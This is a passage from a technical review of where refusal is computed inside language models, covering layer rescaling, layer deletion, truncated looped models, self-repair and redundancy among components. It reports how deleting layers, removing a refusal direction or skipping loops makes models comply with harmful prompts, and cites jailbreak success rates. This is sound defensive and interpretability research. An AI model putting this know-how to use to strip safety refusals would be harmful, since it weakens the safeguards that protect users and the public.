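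A factor of 1.2 is a much larger intervention on seven layers than on one, so two searches with the same α can push the model very different distances from its normal state. The effect of amplifying one more layer may depend on that distance. Researchers can use much larger factors on smaller components. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a defence study, tests factors of 2, 3 and 4 on 1% to 5% of a model's attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module).

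Li and colleagues score refusal from the first 4 to 8 tokens of an answer, and Li, Li and colleagues from the first 32. If amplifying a layer makes the model open with a sentence of sympathy before it declines, the shorter window would miss the refusal and the longer one would catch it. But the longer window is more likely to count a harmless answer as a refusal, such as one on killing time that mentions days when you "cannot" go outside. Either error could change which layer ranks highest if it occurs more often for some layers than for others.

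Searching for the layers where refusal is easiest to read may give yet another answer. *RAS* (2026), a method that scores a model's safety from its internal vectors, uses layers 22–30 for Llama, 27–29 for Gemma and 22–26 for Qwen, chosen by inspecting plots. These late layers don't necessarily conflict with the rescaling results, because a signal can be clearest long after the layers that produced it.

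Testing these explanations directly on Llama-3 would take fairly little compute. Rescaling each of its 32 layers by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 on the original 721 prompts would require about 92,000 answers, most of which could be limited to 8 tokens. Testing all 528 contiguous blocks at one value of α would require about 381,000. The researchers could save every answer, score it with both a phrase list and a judge, and repeat the runs on an OR-Bench sample. They should choose the best layer or block on half of the prompts and measure its effect on the other half. If layer 13 had the largest effect among single layers on both prompt sets, and layers 6–12 had the largest effect among blocks of seven, both original findings would hold and interactions between layers would explain the disagreement. If the best layer or block changed with the prompts, each search would have found only the layers that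 matter for its own test set.

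## Removing layers and running the model at less depth

The rescaling searches changed the size of a layer's output but never set it to zero. Removing a layer does set it to zero, and running a model at less depth skips the later part of its computation. In Llama-2, removing layers points to an earlier part of the network than rescaling them does. In looped models, which apply the same layers several times, refusal weakens when the later passes are skipped, even though every weight is still used.

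### Deleting runs of layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, wanted to know which layers to edit to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts rewritten to get past its refusals). This is the work by Wei Zhao's group that the rescaling study compared with its own. Their search goes like this:

1. Take a harmful prompt and delete layer 1 from the model, then layers 1–2, then 1–3, and so on, up to about half of the layers or until the answers turn into nonsense.
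2. Have GPT-4 judge each answer. If it is harmful, give one point to every layer that was missing.
3. Start again from layer 2, then from layer 3, and continue through the model.
4. Add up the points over all prompts and keep the layers with the most.

Layer 0 always stays, because it is the first to process the embeddings. A 32-layer model allows nearly 400 such deletions for each prompt.

Wei Zhao and colleagues ran this on 100 harmful prompts with Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2. Mistral and Vicuna often answer plain harmful requests, so they needed a safety instruction in the prompt. In all four models, the points went mainly to early layers and almost none to late ones. The top three layers for Llama-2-7B were 4, 5 and 6, and the top five for Mistral-7B were 2 to 6.

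These lists probably include layers that matter little, because the search gives every deleted layer the same credit. Suppose that only layer 5 matters, that any deletion including it leads to a harmful answer, and that the model writes nonsense once more than five layers are gone. The description in the text stops extending a run at its first harmful answer, while the printed algorithm tries every run. The points for one prompt would be:

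| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first harmful answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trying every run | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The top three would be layers 3–5 under the first rule and layers 4–6 under the second. So the published set for Llama-2 could come from a model in which only layer 5 matters. Deleting layers one at a time would avoid this problem, but it might find nothing if no single layer is necessary.

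The range of deletions that produced a harmful answer was also narrow. On one prompt, Llama-2-7B gave an answer that counted as harmful when layers 3–5 were removed, but not when layers 3–6 were. With layers 4–7 removed, it agreed to help and then repeated that it was just an AI. Mistral's answer to one prompt went from harmful to useless when the deletion grew from layers 5–9 to layers 5–11. A layer can therefore fail to earn points because the model breaks without it, regardless of its role in refusal.

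### Why early layers can matter without deciding anything

Li and colleagues write that the two ranges for Llama-2 "differ entirely", which is slightly too strong. Both ranges include layer 6, though layers 4 and 5 fall outside the rescaled block (layers 6–14). The rescaling search even seemed to rule out these two layers, since adding layer 5 to the amplified block sharply lowered the number of refusals.

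One explanation for that drop was that layer 5 reduces refusal. If so, deleting it should make the model refuse more, but deletions around layer 5 produced harmful answers. This evidence is limited because layer 5 was deleted along with its neighbours and the prompts were harmful rather than borderline. Still, it favours the other explanation, that later layers depend on layer 5's output and don't work properly when that output is much too large or missing.

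The layers that turn harm into refusal may depend on earlier layers to work out what the request means. Li, Su and colleagues point out that a model has to identify a request's harmful meaning before refusing it, and they count this as part of the model's general ability. Deleting an early layer could stop the model from combining the request's words into a meaning, so the refusal layers would still work but lack the input they need. Rescaling the same early layers by 1.15 might leave this process mostly intact, so the largest effects would appear in the middle layers, where a small change shifts the balance between refusing and answering.

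If a model can't read a request, it is hard to see how it can give harmful help on the right topic. It may stay on topic partly because the embeddings of the individual words are still in the residual stream, so later layers can pick up the topic without the intent. An example from Wei Zhao and colleagues seems to fit this explanation. With layers 7–11 removed, Llama-2-7B answered a request about secretly siphoning petrol by advising the user to fill up at a petrol station, which GPT-4 counted as a harmful answer. All five layers are inside the rescaled block, so the loss of meaning, if that is what happened, may not be confined to the earliest layers.

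Their comparison of internal states also fits this account. They edited 50 jailbreak prompts, a few tokens at a time, into plain harmful and harmless versions. The states for all three kinds of prompt were very similar in layers 0 to 10, and the harmless ones separated from the rest only in layers 11 to 31. If layers 4 to 6 detected harm by themselves, some separation should appear soon after them, although an average similarity could easily hide a small signal. The researchers conclude that early layers discriminate harmful from harmless queries, which is a stronger claim than the deletions support.

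The matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest would be a good test, because a model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones should refuse both prompts in a pair about equally often. Wei Zhao and colleagues tested their pruned models only on harmful prompts, so their results show when refusal disappears but can't be used to measure the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless prompts.

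Editing ranked the layers differently from deletion. The researchers trained individual layers of Mistral-7B to make safe answers more likely, then tested the model with an automated jailbreak method that had succeeded on 85.0% of attempts before the edits. Editing layer 4 cut this rate to 12.3%, editing layer 13 to 19.0%, and editing layer 26 only to 78.4%. Layer 13 was therefore nearly as good a place to add refusal as layer 4, although the deletion search had not selected it. Editing layers 2–9 together cut the rate to 5.0% but made the model less helpful, which the researchers thought was because it had become too sensitive to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

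### Pruned models and harmless prompts

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* measures refusals of unsafe and benign prompts in four ordinary models after pruning. The pruned layers are those that change the residual stream least, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. They are mostly in the second half of the model, where the deletion search found almost nothing.

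The published safety score is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on benign ones. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the refusal gap:

| Model | Layers removed | Gap before | Gap after (about) | Share of gap kept | Share of maths kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 and 13, of 16 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 39% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16 and 24–26, of 28 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 37% | 0% |
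| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6 and 20–22, of 24 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 29% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8 and 13, of 16 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% | 2% |

Refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. For Qwen, these ranges and the gap imply that refusals of benign prompts also fell, from 51% to at most about 34%. These drops are weak evidence that later layers contribute a good deal to refusal, because none of the pruned models could still do maths, and a phrase search counts unreadable text as an answer.

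Azizi and colleagues pruned the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model and got nearly the opposite result. Among answers that passed their text filter, the model with six layers missing refused 100% of harmful prompts and 88.5% of harmless ones. Only 23% of its answers to harmful prompts passed. It also solved no maths problems, and a model's refusal rate is hardly worth interpreting once its maths score has reached zero. They may have removed different layers, but the scoring is at least as likely a cause of the different result, because their judge sometimes labels broken text as a refusal.

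Removing fewer layers is more informative, and in two ordinary models it reduced maths ability more than refusal. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths accuracy fell from 66.7% to 34.2%, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 98%. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 44.5% to 54.2%, which narrowed the gap between the two rates. The model kept 81% of that gap and 51% of its maths accuracy, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 57). With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B also kept more of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy, though only 35% of its answers to harmful prompts passed the filter.

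### Running the same layers fewer times

Looped models allow a gentler test of depth. A looped (or recurrent-depth) model updates its internal state by applying the same block of weights f again and again:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

where x is the input and h(k) is the state after k loops. The model's final layer then turns the state into a prediction. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops are cheaper. This is truncation, but without the damage that it does to an ordinary model, since these models were built to run at different depths.

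Azizi and colleagues study two families. Ouro, with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, sends the state through its whole stack of layers on every loop and was trained with four loops. Its "Thinking" versions had extra training in reasoning. Huginn-0125 has fixed layers at the start and end, and only the block between them repeats, 32 times on average in training. These are the Ouro results, after the text filter:

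| Model | Loops | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Harmful compliance | Maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 71.6% | 15.1% | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 51.7% |
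| | 2 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 80.0% |

When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking runs only two of its four loops, it keeps 89% of its maths accuracy, solving 83 of 120 problems instead of 93. But it gives real help on 53 harmful prompts instead of 10. At this depth, 99.2% of its answers pass the filter for broken text, so broken text doesn't explain the increase. With a larger judge model, the measured compliance rates are lower but still rise, from 2.7% to 16.3%.

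Removing loops changes refusal differently than rescaling did in Llama-3. Rescaling mostly moved Llama-3's threshold and hardly changed d′ (discrimination). In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, d′ falls from 2.83 at four loops to 2.08 at two and 0.44 at one, so the model is clearly losing the ability to tell which prompts to refuse. It also becomes less inclined to refuse overall.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that refusal is lost before other abilities. Azizi and colleagues compared how much of its refusal gap and how much of its maths accuracy each model keeps at one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the share kept was 24 percentage points lower for the refusal gap than for maths accuracy (95% interval 5 to 43). The difference was 19 points in Ouro-1.4B and 9 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but both intervals include zero, so refusal fell significantly faster than maths in only one of the three models. The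 comparison also depends on the choice of test, since easier maths problems would probably have made the models' general ability look more durable.

Testing whether a model prefers a complying sentence to a fixed refusal, which requires no generated text, supports the loss of refusal in two of the three models. At one loop, both 1.4-billion-parameter models shifted towards the complying sentence more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect. However, this preference doesn't closely track behaviour. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B prefers the complying sentence on 89.5% of harmful prompts, yet it refuses almost as large a share when it writes its own answers.

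### Harm stays readable while refusal weakens

To test whether the shallow models' internal states still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, Azizi and colleagues trained a probe (a simple linear classifier) on the state at the last token after each loop. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. The differences were equally small for the other two models.

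So the information needed to refuse is present after one loop, but a high AUC is fairly easy to reach. The same kind of probe reached 0.975 on Qwen3-1.7B cut to half its layers, a model that solved only one maths problem out of 120. A probe shows that some linear combination of the state separates the prompts, but not whether the rest of the network can use that combination.

The researchers propose that refusal needs the information along a particular direction, which is not yet in place after one loop. They calculated a refusal direction at each depth from the difference between the average states for refused and answered prompts, and compared the one-loop direction with the final one:

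| Model | Cosine with the final direction after one loop | AUC at one loop, fitted probe | AUC at one loop, final direction | Share of refusal gap kept at one loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.412 | 0.960 | 0.880 | 36% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.486 | 0.967 | 0.887 | 16% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.842 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 56% |

They conclude that refusal survives better in models where the direction settles earlier. The largest model fits this, but the two smaller ones are in the wrong order, and three models are too few to establish the pattern.

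Removing the direction at full depth tests whether refusal depends on it. In Ouro-1.4B, refusals of harmful prompts dropped from 95% to 13%, and refusals of harmless ones from 15% to 5%, which is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction in this model. But refusals of harmful prompts dropped only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Either most refusals in the two Thinking models can happen without this direction, or the calculated direction is a poor match for the one they use.

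Adding the final direction to the one-loop state tests whether that direction is what the shallow model lacks. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, adding it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. A random direction of equal length did not match this selective effect. In the other two models, adding the final direction raised both rates by similar amounts, so the refusal gap barely changed (from −0.10 to −0.05 and from 0.35 to 0.37). A missing direction may explain why these models refuse less at one loop, but in two of the three it doesn't explain why they refuse the wrong prompts.

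### Safety training at random depths

Ordinary safety training for these models scores only the answer after the last loop, so it doesn't require earlier states to produce a refusal. Azizi and colleagues tried changing this. They trained small add-on matrices for Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems. They trained one version only on the answer after the last loop, and another on the answer after a loop picked at random for each example.

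At one loop, both versions refused about 98% of harmful prompts. The version trained on the last loop also refused 86.5% of harmless ones, while the version trained at random depths refused 58.5%. Their refusal gaps were 0.118 and 0.399, compared with 0.264 for the original model. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the gap at one loop ranged from 0.024 to 0.118 for the last-loop version and from 0.371 to 0.520 for the random-depth version.

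This is a substantial improvement, though a model that refuses more than half of harmless prompts isn't usable. At two loops, the gap was 0.701 and the model refused 27.5% of harmless prompts, up from 15.1% before training. Azizi and colleagues report no loss of maths accuracy at full depth, where the first run scored 78.3%, the same as the original model. The three seeds averaged 75.0%, or four fewer problems correct out of 120, so a small loss is possible.

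Huginn-0125 refused weakly as released, giving help on 45.5% of harmful prompts at full depth even among the third of answers that passed the filter. The researchers therefore trained it in both ways before testing how refusal changed with depth:

| Loops | Last-loop training: refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Random-depth training: refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.194 | 19.4% | 0.003 | 0.8% |
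| 2 | −0.050 | 43.2% | 0.119 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.453 | 19.4% | 0.379 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 0.523 | 4.0% | 0.458 | 2.7% |
| 32 | 0.570 | 3.1% | 0.532 | 1.9% |

After last-loop training, the model gave harmful help about six times as often at 4 loops as at 32. At 8 loops, a quarter of full depth, the rate was almost the same as at 32. Ouro is therefore not the only model that loses refusal at low depth, but how much depth can be removed before this happens varies a good deal between models.

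Random-depth training kept harmful compliance at or below 4% throughout, which Azizi and colleagues present as a successful repair. But at one loop, the repaired model refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate, and from 4 loops upwards its refusal gap was smaller than that of the model with last-loop training. On Huginn, the repair made the shallow model safer mainly by making it refuse more, whereas on Ouro it also made refusals more accurate.

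### Location in the weights and location in the computation

In an ordinary model, "layer 10" is both a particular set of weights and a particular stage of the computation, because those weights always run after layer 9 and before layer 11. When researchers delete layer 10, they can't tell whether the model needed those weights or another step of processing at that point.

A looped model can run at less depth without losing any weights. Ouro runs its entire stack on every loop, so after two loops it has used every weight twice. Removing loops 3 and 4 takes away no weights, so missing weights can't explain the loss of refusal. The loss shows that refusal depends on later passes in the order of computation. It doesn't show which weights in the stack produce refusal, and it can't confirm or rule out a block of safety layers in Llama-3.

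Training also affects the stage at which refusal appears in the model. Random-depth training moved some accurate refusal earlier, to Ouro's first loop. One pass through the stack can therefore support at least some accurate refusal, so the released model's need for later passes is not a limit of the architecture.

Skipping a single layer in a single loop of Ouro could test whether refusal depends on particular weights or on the stage of computation. A researcher would do this for every combination of layer and loop, measuring the refusal gap and the maths score each time. If skipping one particular layer reduced the gap in whichever loop it was skipped, that would suggest the layer's weights matter. If skipping almost any layer reduced the gap in loop 3 but not in loop 1, the stage would matter more. Both could matter, for example if a layer contributed to refusal only after earlier loops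 had built up a representation of the request.

The stage may even differ between prompts. Azizi and colleagues calculated the refusal gap that would result from choosing, with the outcomes already known, the fewest loops that gave the right behaviour for each prompt. For Ouro-1.4B, the gap would be 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, compared with 0.712 when every prompt gets four. Part of that advantage is luck, since choosing the best of four outcomes would help even if the differences between depths were random. Allowing one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones gave little improvement over a single fixed depth, so the useful depth doesn't depend only on whether a prompt is harmful.

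The models' built-in rule for stopping early doesn't find the right depth either. It gave harmful and harmless prompts almost the same number of loops, with an average difference of at most 0.058 loops. Li, Su and colleagues, who looked only at weights, suggest that the refusal mechanism may be distributed and change with the input.

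## Redundancy and self-repair

Removing one layer may leave the refusal count unchanged, either because several layers can each produce a refusal on their own or because a later layer compensates for the loss. In both cases, a researcher who skips one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. A large drop in refusals is also ambiguous, because the removed layer may only have supplied an input that the refusal layers depend on.

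### Many routes through a residual network

This problem came up in image recognition before it came up in language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each module adds its output to a running total, as transformer layers do. With two modules, f₁ and f₂, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

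A residual network with two modules has four paths, because information can go through either module, through both, or around both. A network with n modules has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one module removes half of them. In older designs such as VGG, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so there is a single path and deleting any layer cuts it.

Veit and colleagues deleted single modules from a trained 110-layer residual network with 54 modules, and single layers from a 15-layer VGG network. Deleting any VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a module had a noticeable effect only if it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, and even then the effect was modest. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more modules at random. With ten deleted, the network had 2⁴⁴ of its 2⁵⁴ paths left, about one in a thousand, and its error rate was around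 0.2.

The number of surviving paths doesn't show how well a particular behaviour survives. The modules are nonlinear, so one can't split the output of f₂ into a part that came through f₁ and a part that went around it. A behaviour could also depend on a small fraction of the paths.

In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the deletion experiment in transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial for predicting text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy on a million tokens of ordinary text. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but either change to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping two neighbours did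 less damage than deleting a layer.

These averages are weak evidence about refusal, which is rare in ordinary text and could disappear without lowering them much. A model that keeps 95% of its accuracy still gets some tokens wrong that it used to get right, and one wrong token at the start of an answer can turn a refusal into compliance. Tasks with many steps seem more fragile. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about half its maths accuracy when Azizi and colleagues removed one layer.

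### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

To measure compensation, researchers compare two versions of the same removal. Let M be the refusal margin, which is the score of a refusing first word minus the score of a complying one. (These scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, are called logits.) The total effect of removing a component is the change in M when every later component recomputes its write. The direct effect is the change in M when all other writes, and the scale of the final normalization, keep their values from the intact run. The difference between the two is

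self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this formula with the logit of the correct next token in place of M. In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 directly to that logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components make up for 60% of the head's direct contribution.

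In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found self-repair in factual recall. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts, such as ones asking which sport a named player played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, while late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair.

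Compensation was fairly regular in that setting. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Rushing and Nanda found much less regularity when they replaced single attention heads on a million tokens of general text, looking mainly at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head improved the prediction.

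Some of this repair needs no later layer at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left. If S is the normalization factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, a head with no other effect on later components changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

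Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30% for normalization's contribution, which they describe in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

This repair matters less for refusal counts than the figure suggests. In models with RMSNorm, the final normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. If the model always picks the top token, this rescaling can't turn an answer into a refusal. Normalization between layers still can, because it changes the input to later modules.

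The formula has a more serious limitation for the layers that rescaling studies select. A layer in the first half of the model can affect refusal almost entirely through later layers, and its direct effect on the first word may be close to zero. Removing it then produces a total effect much larger than the direct one, which Rushing and Nanda would class as downstream breakage when the direct effect is positive. McGrath and colleagues also found large total effects but almost no direct effects in early layers. If one detector of harm takes over from another at layer 9, the formula can't isolate that change. Isolating it would require a measurement closer to the detectors, such as how strongly the layers just after them write along a refusal direction.

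### Compensation that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair is a constant opposition already present in the intact model, rather than a response to damage. If one component adds 1.0 to the logit and a later one reads that output and subtracts 0.7, together they add 0.3. When the first component is removed, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula records 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the first one's work.

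Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then set the core's activation to different values between its normal one and the one it takes on a matched statement with the opposite answer. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is halfway and −1 is the opposite value. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

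contribution = own + γλ

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component opposes the verdict by 1.0 in the intact model and supports it by 0.5 when the core's signal is gone. Ablating the core would therefore raise the component's contribution by 1.5, and a researcher might call the component a backup. Of 81 components, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two further doses reasonably well. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation tested, perhaps because the intervention swapped a value instead of deleting a write, and a swap need not shorten the stream.

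On the dose scale, zero ablation can reverse a component's signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The halfway value is 5, so setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement gives a dose of −1.67, a stronger signal for "false" than any false statement produces. If the activations were 3 and −3, setting the neuron to 0 would put it exactly halfway.

These results come from a single task, measured at a single token, and the researchers chose most of the components because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the 52-to-16 ratio may not hold elsewhere. The distinction still matters for localization. When removing a component has a small total effect, that effect is a fair measure of how much the component changes the intact model's output if a counterweight is always active, but it understates the component's contribution if a backup becomes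 active only after the removal.

### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Compensation also affects rescaling, because later layers can oppose a write more strongly when it is larger. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the writes of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's write, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if two neighbouring writes are equal in length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern.

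They then varied the size of a layer's write, as seen by the next layer, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition strengthened almost in proportion as they enlarged the write, and weakened as they shrank it. Beyond twice the normal size, the opposition began to weaken. When they removed the write, the next layer's write sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing one, particularly in early layers. The response also depended on direction, with the next layer completely reversing one part of the first write and reinforcing another.

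Li and colleagues amplified Llama-3's layers by 1.2, which makes an MLP's write about 1.73 times as large and puts their experiment within the range where opposition grows. Suppose one layer writes 3 and the next removes a fifth of it, leaving 2.4. If both layers' writes become 1.73 times as large, the first writes 5.2 and the second removes 1.73 times a fifth of that, or about 1.8, leaving 3.4. Ignoring normalization, the combined write grows by a factor of 1.41 rather than 1.73. Layers in an amplified block can therefore partly cancel the amplification of their neighbours.

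This might explain why adding layer 11 to the amplified block lowered Llama-3's refusals and then adding layer 12 raised them, with the same pattern for layers 7 and 6 at the other end. Phi-3, whose family lacks the mechanism, showed no such alternation inside its block. But neither did Gemma, even though Patrawala and colleagues found the mechanism in the Gemma family. To test the explanation, researchers would need to amplify one layer and measure the next layer's response along a refusal direction.

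### Redundancy in refusal itself

Most measurements of self-repair concern facts, names or general text, and no study appears to have applied the formula to refusal layer by layer. The most direct report of self-repair in refusal is *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), which found that features critical to refusal became active again when the researchers removed a separate, earlier feature.

There is better evidence that many components write towards refusal at once. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examines individual heads in one model, where the leading head accounts for 11.7% of the refusal-specific writing attributed to heads. The top ten account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs contribute 38% of the total write at the decision point. Skipping one head, or even one layer, in this model would probably leave enough signal for it to refuse most clearly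 harmful requests.

The same measurements show how the contributions of heads within a layer can cancel. Layer 15 contains three of the heads that write most strongly toward refusal, along with one that writes against it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, reports that removing 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppress refusal, cut harmful outputs to below 10%. Skipping a layer with equally strong heads of both kinds could have no net effect, even without redundancy or repair, but removing its heads one at a time would reveal them.

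Training can add redundancy too. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that one attention head's self-repair increased during fine-tuning on a task about names. Safety training is also fine-tuning on a particular behaviour, so it might build backups for refusal, but that is an extrapolation from one head on a different task. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that deliberately builds such backups. It finds a direction on which refusal depends, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats. In a localization study of such a model, removing any one of these directions could change little, although each can trigger refusal by itself.

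### Four toy circuits

Here are four simple circuits, each with an earlier layer P and a later layer Q. The model refuses if the refusal signal reaches 2.

- Two writers: on a harmful request, P and Q each write 3.
- Main layer and backup: P writes 3. Q writes nothing unless P's write is missing, in which case it writes 3.
- Detector and writer: P writes a harm signal of 3, which isn't itself a refusal. Q reads it and writes a refusal signal of the same size.
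- Support layer and writer: Q detects harm and writes 3, but works only if P has added a constant that is the same on every request.

On a borderline request, the refusal signal in each intact circuit is 1.5, so the model answers. In the circuit with two writers, each writer contributes 0.75. The last column shows the result for this request when P's write is twice its normal size.

| Circuit | Harmful request, intact | Skip P | Skip P and Q | Borderline request, amplify P |
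|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two writers | 6, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 2.25, refuses |
| Main layer and backup | 3, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 3, refuses |
| Detector and writer | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 0, answers | 3, refuses |
| Support layer and writer | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 0, answers | 1.5, answers |

Refusals alone don't distinguish the two writers from the main layer and its backup. We also can't tell the detector from the support layer by skipping them. Amplifying them does reveal the difference here, but only because Q still works when the support layer's constant doubles. If the larger constant made Q respond too strongly, amplifying the support layer would also turn the borderline request into a refusal.

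A layer may therefore matter even if removing it alone has no effect. P writes half of the refusal signal in the circuit with two writers, and all of it in the circuit with a backup, yet skipping P changes no answer in either. Wei Zhao and colleagues partly avoided this problem by deleting runs of neighbouring layers from Llama-2, which can remove a layer together with a nearby backup. But to remove layers 6 and 13 together, they would have had to delete all eight layers from 6 to 13, which could easily break the model for other reasons.

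A large effect on refusal doesn't show that a layer computes it, as the support layer illustrates. In an extreme case, removing the first layer of a real model ruins its predictions in general. Refusals would presumably disappear too, but that wouldn't show that the first layer computes refusal. A capability test would detect this general damage, but it wouldn't identify a layer that supplies a constant on which only the refusal layers depend.

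Amplifying a layer can make a model refuse borderline requests even when the layer isn't necessary for refusal. In both redundant circuits, doubling P's write makes the model refuse the borderline request, although it can refuse harmful requests without P. The rise from 139 to 371 refusals in Llama-3 shows that layers 6 to 12 can push borderline requests over the threshold, but not that refusal depends on those layers or that no others could replace them.

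### Removing two layers together

One way to look for redundancy is to skip two layers separately and then together. If "loss" is the number of refusals that disappear, then

interaction = loss(P and Q) − loss(P) − loss(Q)

For one harmful request, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in both redundant circuits. In the other two circuits, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing either layer stops the refusal. A positive interaction suggests that the layers can replace each other, and a negative one suggests that refusal depends on both.

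Measuring the refusal signal instead of counting refusals also distinguishes the redundant circuits. With two independent writers, removing either one lowers the signal by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is 0. With a main layer and its backup, the signal falls by 3 only when both are removed, so the interaction is 3. Refusal counts can't distinguish two independent contributions from a backup when each contribution is large enough to pass the threshold alone. A study of joint removal should therefore report the refusal margin as well as the count, as long as the model is still coherent.

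A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, few enough to test them all. Interpreting the results is harder. Removing any two layers may do more damage than the sum of the separate removals, simply because a damaged model tolerates further damage less well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) includes a useful control for this. It searches for known backup heads in GPT-2 small by first removing the heads that normally complete a sentence with the right name. Its ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. When the search began by removing random heads that did similar damage, the AUC was 0.426. Finding the backups therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how badly the model was damaged. A refusal study could compare each pair of layers suspected of redundancy with pairs whose removal reduces maths accuracy by the same amount.

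### Swapping writes and freezing responses

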